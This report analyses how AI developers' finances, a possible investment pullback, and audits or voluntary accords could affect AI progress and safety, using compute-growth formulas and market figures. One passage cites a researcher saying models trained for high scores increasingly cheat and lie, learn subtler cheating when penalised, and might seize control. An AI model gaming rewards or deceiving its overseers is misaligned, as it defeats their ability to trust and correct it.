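where s is its share of the savings, B is b multiplied by the amount sold, and k is the cost of each unit of safety data. Fines for accidents raise B, while subsidies lower k. If β is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling B and halving k both increase the amount of safety data by 59%. But the fine takes money from companies and the subsidy takes it from taxpayers. They also arrive at different times. A developer that expects to run out of money next year has little reason to fear a fine in three years, but a subsidy makes safety work cheaper today.

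An audit works differently, because it checks whether a model meets a minimum standard. If the developer would have exceeded the standard anyway, nothing changes. Otherwise, the developer has to invest more, however small its share of the savings. Tsoy finds that minimum standards increase safety investment whether they apply to the developer or to its customers. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak standards could backfire, but this does not happen in Tsoy's. Very strict standards could reduce profits so much that businesses adopt AI more slowly or the developer leaves the market.

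Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers will not pay much to prevent harm that falls on strangers, so b may be close to zero for a harm such as a biological attack. The developer in the model also never runs short of cash. A real developer might skip an investment that would pay for itself in two years because it needs the money now.

### Which outside checks would hold when cash is short?

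On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company that needed money could ignore it without breaking the law. The accord might have some force for listed companies, because investors could sue a company that falsely claimed to be following it. That would apply to Anthropic now and more fully to OpenAI once it lists.

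Hosting outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, costs so little that lack of cash is not a good reason to stop. The pressure to stop would come if the evaluators found a problem that would delay an important launch. They have no legal power to stop the launch, and the company that invited them can limit what they see. Their best protection would be a right to publish without the company's permission, because customers and regulators would then notice if the company sent them away.

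Evidence from mining suggests that publicity can improve safety even when the information is not new. After a 2010 American law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, injuries fell, although the records were already public. Christensen and co-authors, whom Gilje and Wittry cite, found that the mines also became less productive, so the owners seem to have accepted a cost. A similar rule could require AI developers to include evaluators' findings in their reports to investors.

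Illinois's audit law is the firmest of these checks because a developer cannot cancel a legal obligation in a bad year. How much it protects the public depends on what the auditors measure. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, the company can rewrite the framework before the audit, much as Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI research in February 2026. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may also be reluctant to lose a client. Gilje and Wittry found that when the government moved its inspectors farther away, violations rose at mines owned by publicly listed companies but not at privately owned mines. If AI developers respond in the same way, Illinois will need auditors who visit often and answer to the state, especially for companies under pressure from shareholders.

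## Has an investment pullback begun, and how far would one slow AI?

By December 2026 investors had become less willing to fund OpenAI, but spending on AI computing was still rising fast. If companies started to buy fewer chips, the effect on new models would take a year or more to appear. The cutback could then delay the most capable systems by a few months to several years, depending on how much AI progress relies on ever more computing.

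### How missed sales could reach the chip factories

If investors doubt that a developer's sales will recover, the developer raises less money from selling shares and has to order less computing for future years.

Doubts about a developer also spread to the companies that build its data centres, because they borrow against its promises to pay. OpenAI has committed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle, a cloud company, according to the German report *OpenAI-Umsatzlücke*. Oracle has to pay for buildings and chips before OpenAI pays it any rent. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly warned colleagues that the company might be unable to honour future contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Smaller cloud companies (neoclouds), such as CoreWeave, are more exposed. They borrow to buy chips and then rent them out, so lenders want to know whether the customers will pay.

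Chipmakers sometimes reassure lenders by guaranteeing part of a customer's debt or rent. Nvidia's possible losses from such guarantees reached $118 billion by the end of October, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* (2026) reports that about $105 billion of that supports a single OpenAI project in Ohio. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia could lose a customer and have to cover some of OpenAI's bills.

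Nvidia has tried to get others to carry more of this risk. In August, banks and asset managers such as Goldman Sachs and Apollo said they might provide up to $500 billion to finance chip purchases by Nvidia's customers. These were statements of intent, and none of the money had arrived by mid-November. Nvidia was willing to guarantee up to 25% of a project's cost, but investors wanted a larger guarantee for weaker borrowers. Broadcom, another chipmaker, had guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic.

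Large cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft rely less on lenders, but they too would order fewer chips if they expected fewer customers. Nvidia would be left with components it had already ordered, which would give it a reason to cut prices or help more chip buyers borrow. Some of the shortfall would therefore reduce chipmakers' profits before it reduced the number of chips in use.

### Investors have become choosier

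In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and postponed its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). It secured about $11 billion on 6 November (Al Bayan, *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*), but was still struggling to raise the rest in early December. One adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

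The $10 billion cut matters more as a sign of investors' mood than for what it would have bought. At OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026, it would have lasted

$10 billion ÷ $45 billion × 12 ≈ 2.7 months.

Investors also became nervous about much richer companies. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value in late October after reporting their quarterly results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell 13% in a day, though slower growth in search revenue was part of the reason. In November, 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

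Tech stocks fell again on 4 December on news that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. CoreWeave lost 12% and Nvidia almost 8% (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). In Tokyo, SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by almost 9%. But Nvidia was also late with a regulatory filing, and its shares had already dropped about 27% in four weeks, according to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026). Landymore adds that investors feared stricter regulation after the Democrats' success in the midterm elections. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall was due to OpenAI's revenue.

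Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day. If investors had been giving up on AI developers in general, they would probably have sold Anthropic too.

Nvidia's financing also mixes caution with growth. Colette Kress, who became its interim chief executive in November, promised to be more selective about which customers it supports. Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter, but its possible losses from guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것* (박, 2026). Investors in the companies that Nvidia funds did not seem to expect a sudden withdrawal. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, both rose more than 10% in after-hours trading following Nvidia's comments, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding*.

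### Spending on computing is still rising

Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees from its November listing and a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). By 3 December its shares were 45% above their listing price, Hindustan Times reports. This is strong evidence that AI developers can still raise money, though a little weaker than it looks, because the seven companies paid $26 billion of the total and several of them sell chips or computing to Anthropic. They have a reason to invest even if they doubt the shares are good value.

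*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the largest cloud companies also raised their spending plans between January and October.

| Planned capital expenditure for 2026 | In January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
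| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion. It later lowered the figure because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

Plans for 2027 are larger still. SpaceX intends to spend $278 billion, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Nvidia raised its commitments for components and manufacturing from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it evidently expects to sell many more chips.

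A pullback in AI computing investment had therefore not begun by early December, although OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. Spending plans may be slow to reflect the change in mood, since the cloud companies announced theirs in October, before OpenAI's revenue miss became public. NDTV Profit cautions that the miss alone does not show that chip orders have weakened.

### A formula for slower progress

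*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how a pullback would affect AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's computing for research and training grew at nearly the same rate, and the paper argues that this growth drove the increase in the horizon.

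In their theory, a model's horizon, Y, depends on the computing used to train it, C, multiplied by the quality of its training methods, A:

Y = F(AC).

Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use an amount of computing E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too. More computing therefore helps twice, by making training runs larger and by improving the methods. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the horizon grows in proportion to computing:

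future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

To estimate the past rates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation. To convert dollars into computing power, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked the theory on two families of freely downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their training methods but use different amounts of computing. On logarithmic scales, a single straight-line relationship between computing and horizon explained about 91% of the variation in horizon within the families. The benefit of more computing seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other tests. They do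 not consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the formula to spending forecasts OpenAI had made in 2025, in which compute growth slowed from about 2028. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% would take seven years longer than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown starts. If extra computing also becomes less useful as models grow, the delay in reaching 50% success on week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

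These dates are outdated because OpenAI has since planned to spend far more. The formula is still useful for asking what would happen if OpenAI, or the whole industry, couldn't afford those plans.

### What if compute growth halved?

Suppose that computing and the horizon both double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. If the rate of growth in computing halves, computing doubles every 14 months, or grows 1.8-fold a year. By the formula, the horizon then also doubles every 14 months.

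Now suppose that the best model can do 16-hour tasks. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon has to double 3.38 times. That would take

3.38 × 7 ≈ 24 months without the slowdown, and 3.38 × 14 ≈ 47 months with it.

Compute growth can halve without anyone cutting spending. A company with 100 chips that buys 230 more in a year has 3.3 times as many. If it buys another 230 the following year, its total grows only 1.7-fold, and the year after that 1.4-fold. Better chips would soften the slowdown, but keeping purchases level could still slow progress a lot. A developer that rents its computing would see its compute growth slow sooner, because the same rent buys more computing only if prices fall.

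### Faster progress since 2025

Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later corrected some of its estimates downwards, and other estimates from the spring were closer to four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

If the old proportion had held, computing would have grown roughly eightfold a year as well. But OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts grew only about 3.1-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Computing per watt would have had to grow 2.6-fold a year to make up the difference, which is not plausible. The comparison is rough, because it covers one company and includes machines that serve customers, but it suggests the proportion has changed.

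There are two possible explanations for this. Developers may be getting more capability from each increase in computing, perhaps because they have better ways to use it. In that case, halving compute growth could still halve horizon growth, but from a faster starting rate. Or much of the recent progress may have come from improvements that did not need more computing, and a pullback would matter less. We cannot determine which is right from the horizon data alone.

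The table applies the formula to both doubling times, again starting from 16-hour tasks. The last column allows for contracts by assuming that a cut in orders takes 15 months to affect the machines a developer has.

| Task length and earlier doubling time | Months if nothing slows | Months if compute growth halves now | Months if it halves after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, doubling every 7 months | 24 | 47 | 32 |
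| One working month, doubling every 4 months | 14 | 27 | 14 |
| One working year, doubling every 7 months | 49 | 98 | 83 |
| One working year, doubling every 4 months | 28 | 56 | 41 |

At the faster pace, models would reach month-long tasks before a cut in orders today had any effect. Year-long tasks would arrive about 13 months late. A pullback that started in 2027 might therefore delay the next few generations of models only slightly but delay later ones substantially. Nobody can check such forecasts closely yet, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

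### Progress without more computing

The formula may exaggerate the effect of a pullback because researchers can find better methods without larger machines. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods make training about 3.5 times as effective each year, though their margin of error runs from about two to 37 times. In the theory, the horizon's growth depends on the sum of two growth rates, one for computing and one for methods. Expressed as continuous yearly rates, these are about 1.35 and 1.27. If methods kept improving at the same speed while compute growth halved, the sum would fall from

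1.35 + 1.27 = 2.62 to 0.68 + 1.27 = 1.95,

which is a drop of about a quarter instead of a half. A seven-month doubling time would become about nine and a half months.

But researchers also use a lot of computing to test ideas for better methods by training many smaller models, so fewer chips would slow that search too. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing goes into final training runs. When they allow for the contribution of human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%. The true reduction is probably between a quarter and a half, unless AI changes how research is done.

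If computing stopped growing, researchers could also keep running experiments on the chips they had. Taken literally, the formula implies that progress would stop, but in the equation for A, methods keep improving with a constant amount of computing, by a smaller percentage each year. A developer could move machines from serving customers to research, although one short of revenue would have good reason to do the opposite.

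The hardest objection to assess is that AI helps with its own research. Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Their version with human researchers gives a rough idea of how much help would be needed. To cancel out a halving of compute growth, research labour would have to grow something like five- or sixfold a year, while OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. A company cannot hire people that fast, but it could run more AI agents. OpenAI already gives GPT-6.2 Astra its High rating for helping to improve AI.

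Those agents need chips to run on and still have to test their ideas with experiments, so a shortage of computing would limit them as well as human researchers. But if better software let each chip do much more useful research, a pullback could have far less effect than the formula predicts.

### Who could keep building?

A pullback by investors would not force the richest companies to stop. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS. If they had spent only what their operations brought in, the total would have been

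$230.4 billion − $31.8 billion = $198.6 billion,

which is 14% less but still 88% more than a year earlier. In practice the cut would be uneven, since Microsoft could cover its spending and the other four could not. They might also choose to cut further to please shareholders.

Governments can invest for reasons other than profit. A group of investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, was expected to be the largest participant in OpenAI's funding round. The deal would give OpenAI the option to lease new computing capacity in the region, according to CNA's *OpenAI slashes funding target by $10 billion amid tech rout, FT reports*.

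If OpenAI alone ran short of money, another developer could use many of the machines it gave up. Anthropic, which is short of computing capacity, would presumably want them. Frontier AI might then advance almost as quickly, with a different company in the lead. A broad pullback by the cloud companies would slow progress much more, because nobody else could easily replace their spending of more than $700 billion a year.

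### What survived two earlier busts

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies borrowed heavily, in some cases from equipment makers such as Lucent, to lay fibre-optic cable. After share prices collapsed in 2000, many could not repay their debts. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million, a small fraction of what its network had cost. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, and the cables' cheap spare capacity helped later internet companies.

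AI data centres could pass to new owners in the same way, and those owners could charge less because they had paid less. But fibre-optic cables last for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so cheap second-hand chips would sustain progress for less time than cheap cables did.

Funding for AI fell sharply in the late 1980s, when companies and the American military lost patience with expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. Research continued on smaller budgets. By 1989 a team at Bell Labs had trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s. Computers also kept getting faster, because offices and households were buying them for other purposes. Chip development now depends more on AI spending. Nvidia earned about 93% of its latest quarterly revenue from data centres, so it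 would have less money to develop better chips if AI companies bought fewer of them.

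## Would a pullback make AI safer?

A pullback would make AI safer if it delayed the most dangerous systems and people used the delay to prepare for them. It could also reduce the money and political support for safety work. Much of that harm would come before any delay, because share prices can halve in weeks, while a cut in orders for computing power takes a year or more to slow new models.

### What could people do with more time?

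Some researchers already want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to money. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that can stop OpenAI's releases, though he speaks only for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of AI systems seizing control at roughly 50% if people build them as fast and as easily as they can. Developers train models to earn high scores, and the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. No known fix is reliable, so an extra year of research could be valuable.

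More time could also help lawmakers. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The November 2026 elections left the Democrats with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If Trump doesn't change his mind, a strong law may have to wait until the next president takes office in January 2029. Delaying the most dangerous systems by a year or two could mean that they arrive after such a law rather than before it.

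A pullback might also weaken the incentive to race. If investors stopped paying more for a company each time it released a model, launching a month early would earn it less, but only if customer demand was weak too. The relief might also be brief. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how technologies spread, and finds that heavy investment makes booms and busts larger and that companies race to meet demand again when it recovers quickly. The paper recommends slowing investment during the boom, which suggests that a mild pullback now would be safer than a crash later.

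### Donors who own AI shares

A fall in AI shares would also reduce funding for AI safety, according to Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of the field's donors have stakes in companies such as Meta and Anthropic, and their other investments would probably fall at the same time. Some hold AI shares deliberately, because they should be worth most when AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most urgent. If a crash slowed AI, the donors would have less money but more time.

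This hedge fails if shares fall and AI doesn't slow down. Todd notes that this could happen because investment might hold up and past spending has paid for some of the next few years' computing. In late November 2026, Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85, 11% below their listing price, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The big cloud companies were still planning to spend more.

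The sums at stake are enormous. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate that Anthropic's charitable fund, the shares its employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts were worth $156 billion at $95 a share. That is about 1.64 billion shares, so at the November low they were worth

1.64 billion × $73.85 ≈ $121 billion.

Eight days later, they were worth almost $200 billion. Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' separate pledge to give away 80% of their own stakes is not legally binding. But if the shares fell to half their listing price and 1% of their remaining value went to AI safety, the field would still receive about $680 million. A crash would be more likely to slow the growth of safety funding than to end it, though groups that depend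 on a single donor's yearly grants could close.

### Would a crash discredit the people who gave warnings?

Todd also worries that people who warned about AI would seem to have raised a false alarm. He doesn't think that would be fair, because a 50% fall in AI shares would push his forecasts back by perhaps a couple of years and hardly change how much he thinks the world should spend on safety.

Anton Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash could reduce the influence of experts on advanced AI, who gained it by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than most people expected. If investors lost a fortune, politicians would remember the boldest predictions and trust those experts less. Support for building data centres would weaken, but so would support for rules to prevent catastrophes, which make sense only to people who expect very capable AI. Populists could dismiss serious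 claims about AI and campaign for cruder restrictions.

Leicht thinks all of this could happen while AI kept improving. Investors have made bets that cannot all succeed, for example on developers and on smaller companies that sell products built on the developers' models. If one group keeps most of the profits, investors in the other will lose money, however good the models are. He wants people who work on AI policy to plan for this. He advises those who made bold forecasts to stay quiet for a while, because explaining why they were technically right would only remind politicians of the forecasts. He also thinks it could help if politicians stopped judging AI by its latest products, since some of the worst risks come from models that companies use internally.

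The effect of a crash on AI safety would depend heavily on its cause. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong post, expects funders, journalists and talented young people to lose interest in AI safety after a crash. It sees extra time as the main benefit, because a bubble would mean that today's models are not close to matching humans at most tasks. But it also accepts that AI could transform the economy without developers profiting, because competitors can offer similar models cheaply. In that case, the public might dismiss AI as hype just as it was becoming dangerous.

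The market falls of November 2026 did not noticeably reduce political concern about AI. That concern had helped cause the falls, which CNA attributes partly to fear of regulation after the midterm elections. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. This is only a partial test, because the slump was short and models were still improving quickly. In the same month, the research organisation METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, which led many forecasters to expect dangerous systems sooner.

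In *AI #194*, the commentator Zvi expects some people to declare these forecasters discredited if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, even though most of the forecasters gave only probabilities. A crash that year would make that claim more persuasive.

### An opening to restrict AI companies

Some campaigners hope for a crash. Remmelt, who writes on LessWrong and the EA Forum, has argued that it would be the best chance to restrict AI developers. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist new rules, and that journalists would turn against them. Artists, environmentalists, privacy campaigners and others who already dislike the industry could unite behind restrictions. Remmelt agrees with Todd that people would ridicule warnings about extremely powerful AI, so he would rely on these groups' complaints instead.

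One reader, Seth Herd, complained that the post did not say how to prepare. Another, Knight Lee, doubted that a crash would change politicians' views much, because developers would probably fail at different times, larger companies would buy them, and people would keep using AI. He expected the angriest people to be investors, who are used to losing money on risky bets. Remmelt replied that one big failure would spread doubt across the industry, but he conceded that a crash alone would not stop developers and that a political movement would have to.

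Opponents of the industry gained strength in 2026 without a crash. Leading the Future, a group that started with more than $100 million to help elect opponents of AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Groups that support AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. In November, voters backed new restrictions on data centres or rejected new data centres in 44 of the 45 local and state votes with complete counts, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*.

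A crash could even weaken the campaign for regulation. Canelakes notes that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A developer struggling to stay in business would be unlikely to make such a gift.

### Would China gain?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. The Americans would lay off staff and raise prices. Chinese developers have a wider mix of state and private funding and concentrate on cheap models that anyone can download, so they could win customers in poorer countries. China might then use its systems to spy on those countries or shut them down. The article's assumption that AI models had stopped improving much proved wrong in 2026, but its argument about prices doesn't depend on it.

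American developers would have less room to be careful if their lead shrank. This is a bigger concern than China selling more cheap models, which would not by itself give it the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's promises to delay a dangerous model would no longer apply if it had a strong Chinese rival without good safeguards. Governments have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety rules look more costly to a country if it thinks others have no comparable ones.

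How much China would catch up depends partly on how much it copies. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing models from American developers. If so, slower American progress would slow China too.

A pullback could also shorten the time developers have to study a dangerous ability before ordinary users can run a model that has it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calls this period a governance window. Suppose that without a pullback, a leading developer would build a model in 2028 that can design biological weapons, and cheaper computing would let ordinary users run an equivalent in 2031. If a pullback delayed the developer's model until 2029 but did not affect the cheaper version, the window would shrink from three years to two. The paper therefore suggests that heavy investment by a careful company might improve safety. But downloadable models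 have followed the leading ones by only a few months and often build on the same methods, so delaying the leading models would probably delay the downloadable ones too.

### What a failing developer might do

A developer that runs short of money can cut research much faster than it can get out of its data-centre contracts. Safety research brings in few sales in the short term, so safety staff might be among the first to lose their jobs, although a company that needed to reassure business customers or regulators would have a reason to keep them.

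A failed developer would probably find a buyer. Knight Lee suggested that Microsoft might absorb OpenAI. A buyer of the whole company would probably inherit its legal obligations, but a buyer of only the models might not, and neither would be bound by the developer's voluntary safety promises. The buyer could be more or less careful than the seller. For example, if Anthropic had been sold to Google, Meta or xAI, its models would have gone to a company that received a lower safety grade in July 2025.

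A struggling company might also turn to the government. Chatham House expects American developers to seek more military contracts after a crash, because the government is a reliable customer. A company close to bankruptcy would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the Pentagon's terms. A government that rescued a developer could insist on better security and testing, but it might equally insist on faster development. The White House already pays attention to the industry's share prices. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive sent markets down, Trump stepped in to get him reinstated.

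Failed projects would leave many chips idle. Another of Remmelt's readers, Vladimir Nesov, expected computing to become cheap after a crash. Academic safety researchers could then afford larger experiments, but criminals could also run more copies of downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Remmelt worried that researchers who no longer had to improve a product would use the spare chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI. According to Futurism's *One Man's Bubble*, the investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that some bubbles speed up technological progress even after they burst.

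The surviving companies would be those with other income, such as Google, or with rich backers. They could hire the failed companies' researchers and take over half-built data centres. Governments would find three developers easier to supervise than six, and three could more easily agree to slow down. But each would have more power, and Google's record in 2025 gives little reason to expect more careful testing from a profitable company. A crash could also bankrupt many of the businesses that build products on the developers' models. In Tsoy's theory, competition between those businesses raises spending on safety, so with less of it the surviving developers would have less reason to spend on safety.

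### Pressure first, pullback later

The same company can go through the pressure pathway and then the pullback pathway. While managers still hope to recover, they have good reason to hurry launches, because a successful one could persuade investors to fund them. They may also gamble more as the company's value falls, since its owners have less to lose. If investors still refuse, the company gives up on growth and cuts its orders and staff. The public could therefore face a period of hurried launches well before AI progress slowed.

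The order matters because the worst risks may come soon. Wiblin thinks AI could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. The banker Praveen Agrawal told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep new models coming through 2028 (*Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, 2026). If both are right, a pullback that started in 2027 would come too late to delay the first systems that can automate AI research, but the hurry before it would still do harm. If the most dangerous systems are further away, the delay could still help. Zvi takes 2027 seriously as a possible turning point but also advises people to prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

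A rough formula shows what the result depends on:

net reduction in risk = R × g × d − h × e.

Suppose the most dangerous systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they arrive on time, and each extra month of preparation removes 1% of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the pullback makes the developer hurry for 12 months, and each of those months adds 0.05 points to the risk. These numbers are invented. If the pullback delays the systems by 13 months, as in the earlier estimate for year-long tasks, the delay removes 1.3 points of risk and the hurry adds 0.6, so the pullback lowers the risk by 0.7 points.

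Layoffs and weaker regulation could erase this gain. If half the safety researchers lost their jobs and preparation went half as fast, the delay would remove only 0.65 points, barely more than hurrying added. If the crash also weakened support for regulation enough to raise R from 10% to 11%, the world would be worse off.

The pullback would also have to affect most of the industry for the time gained to outweigh the harm. If only OpenAI ran out of money, it would rush its launches as it failed, and AI development overall would slow very little. A broad pullback would allow more time for safety work, especially if developers kept their safety teams and outside donors kept funding independent research. Governments could make a good outcome more likely by passing testing rules before a crash, because a company in trouble would still have to obey them.
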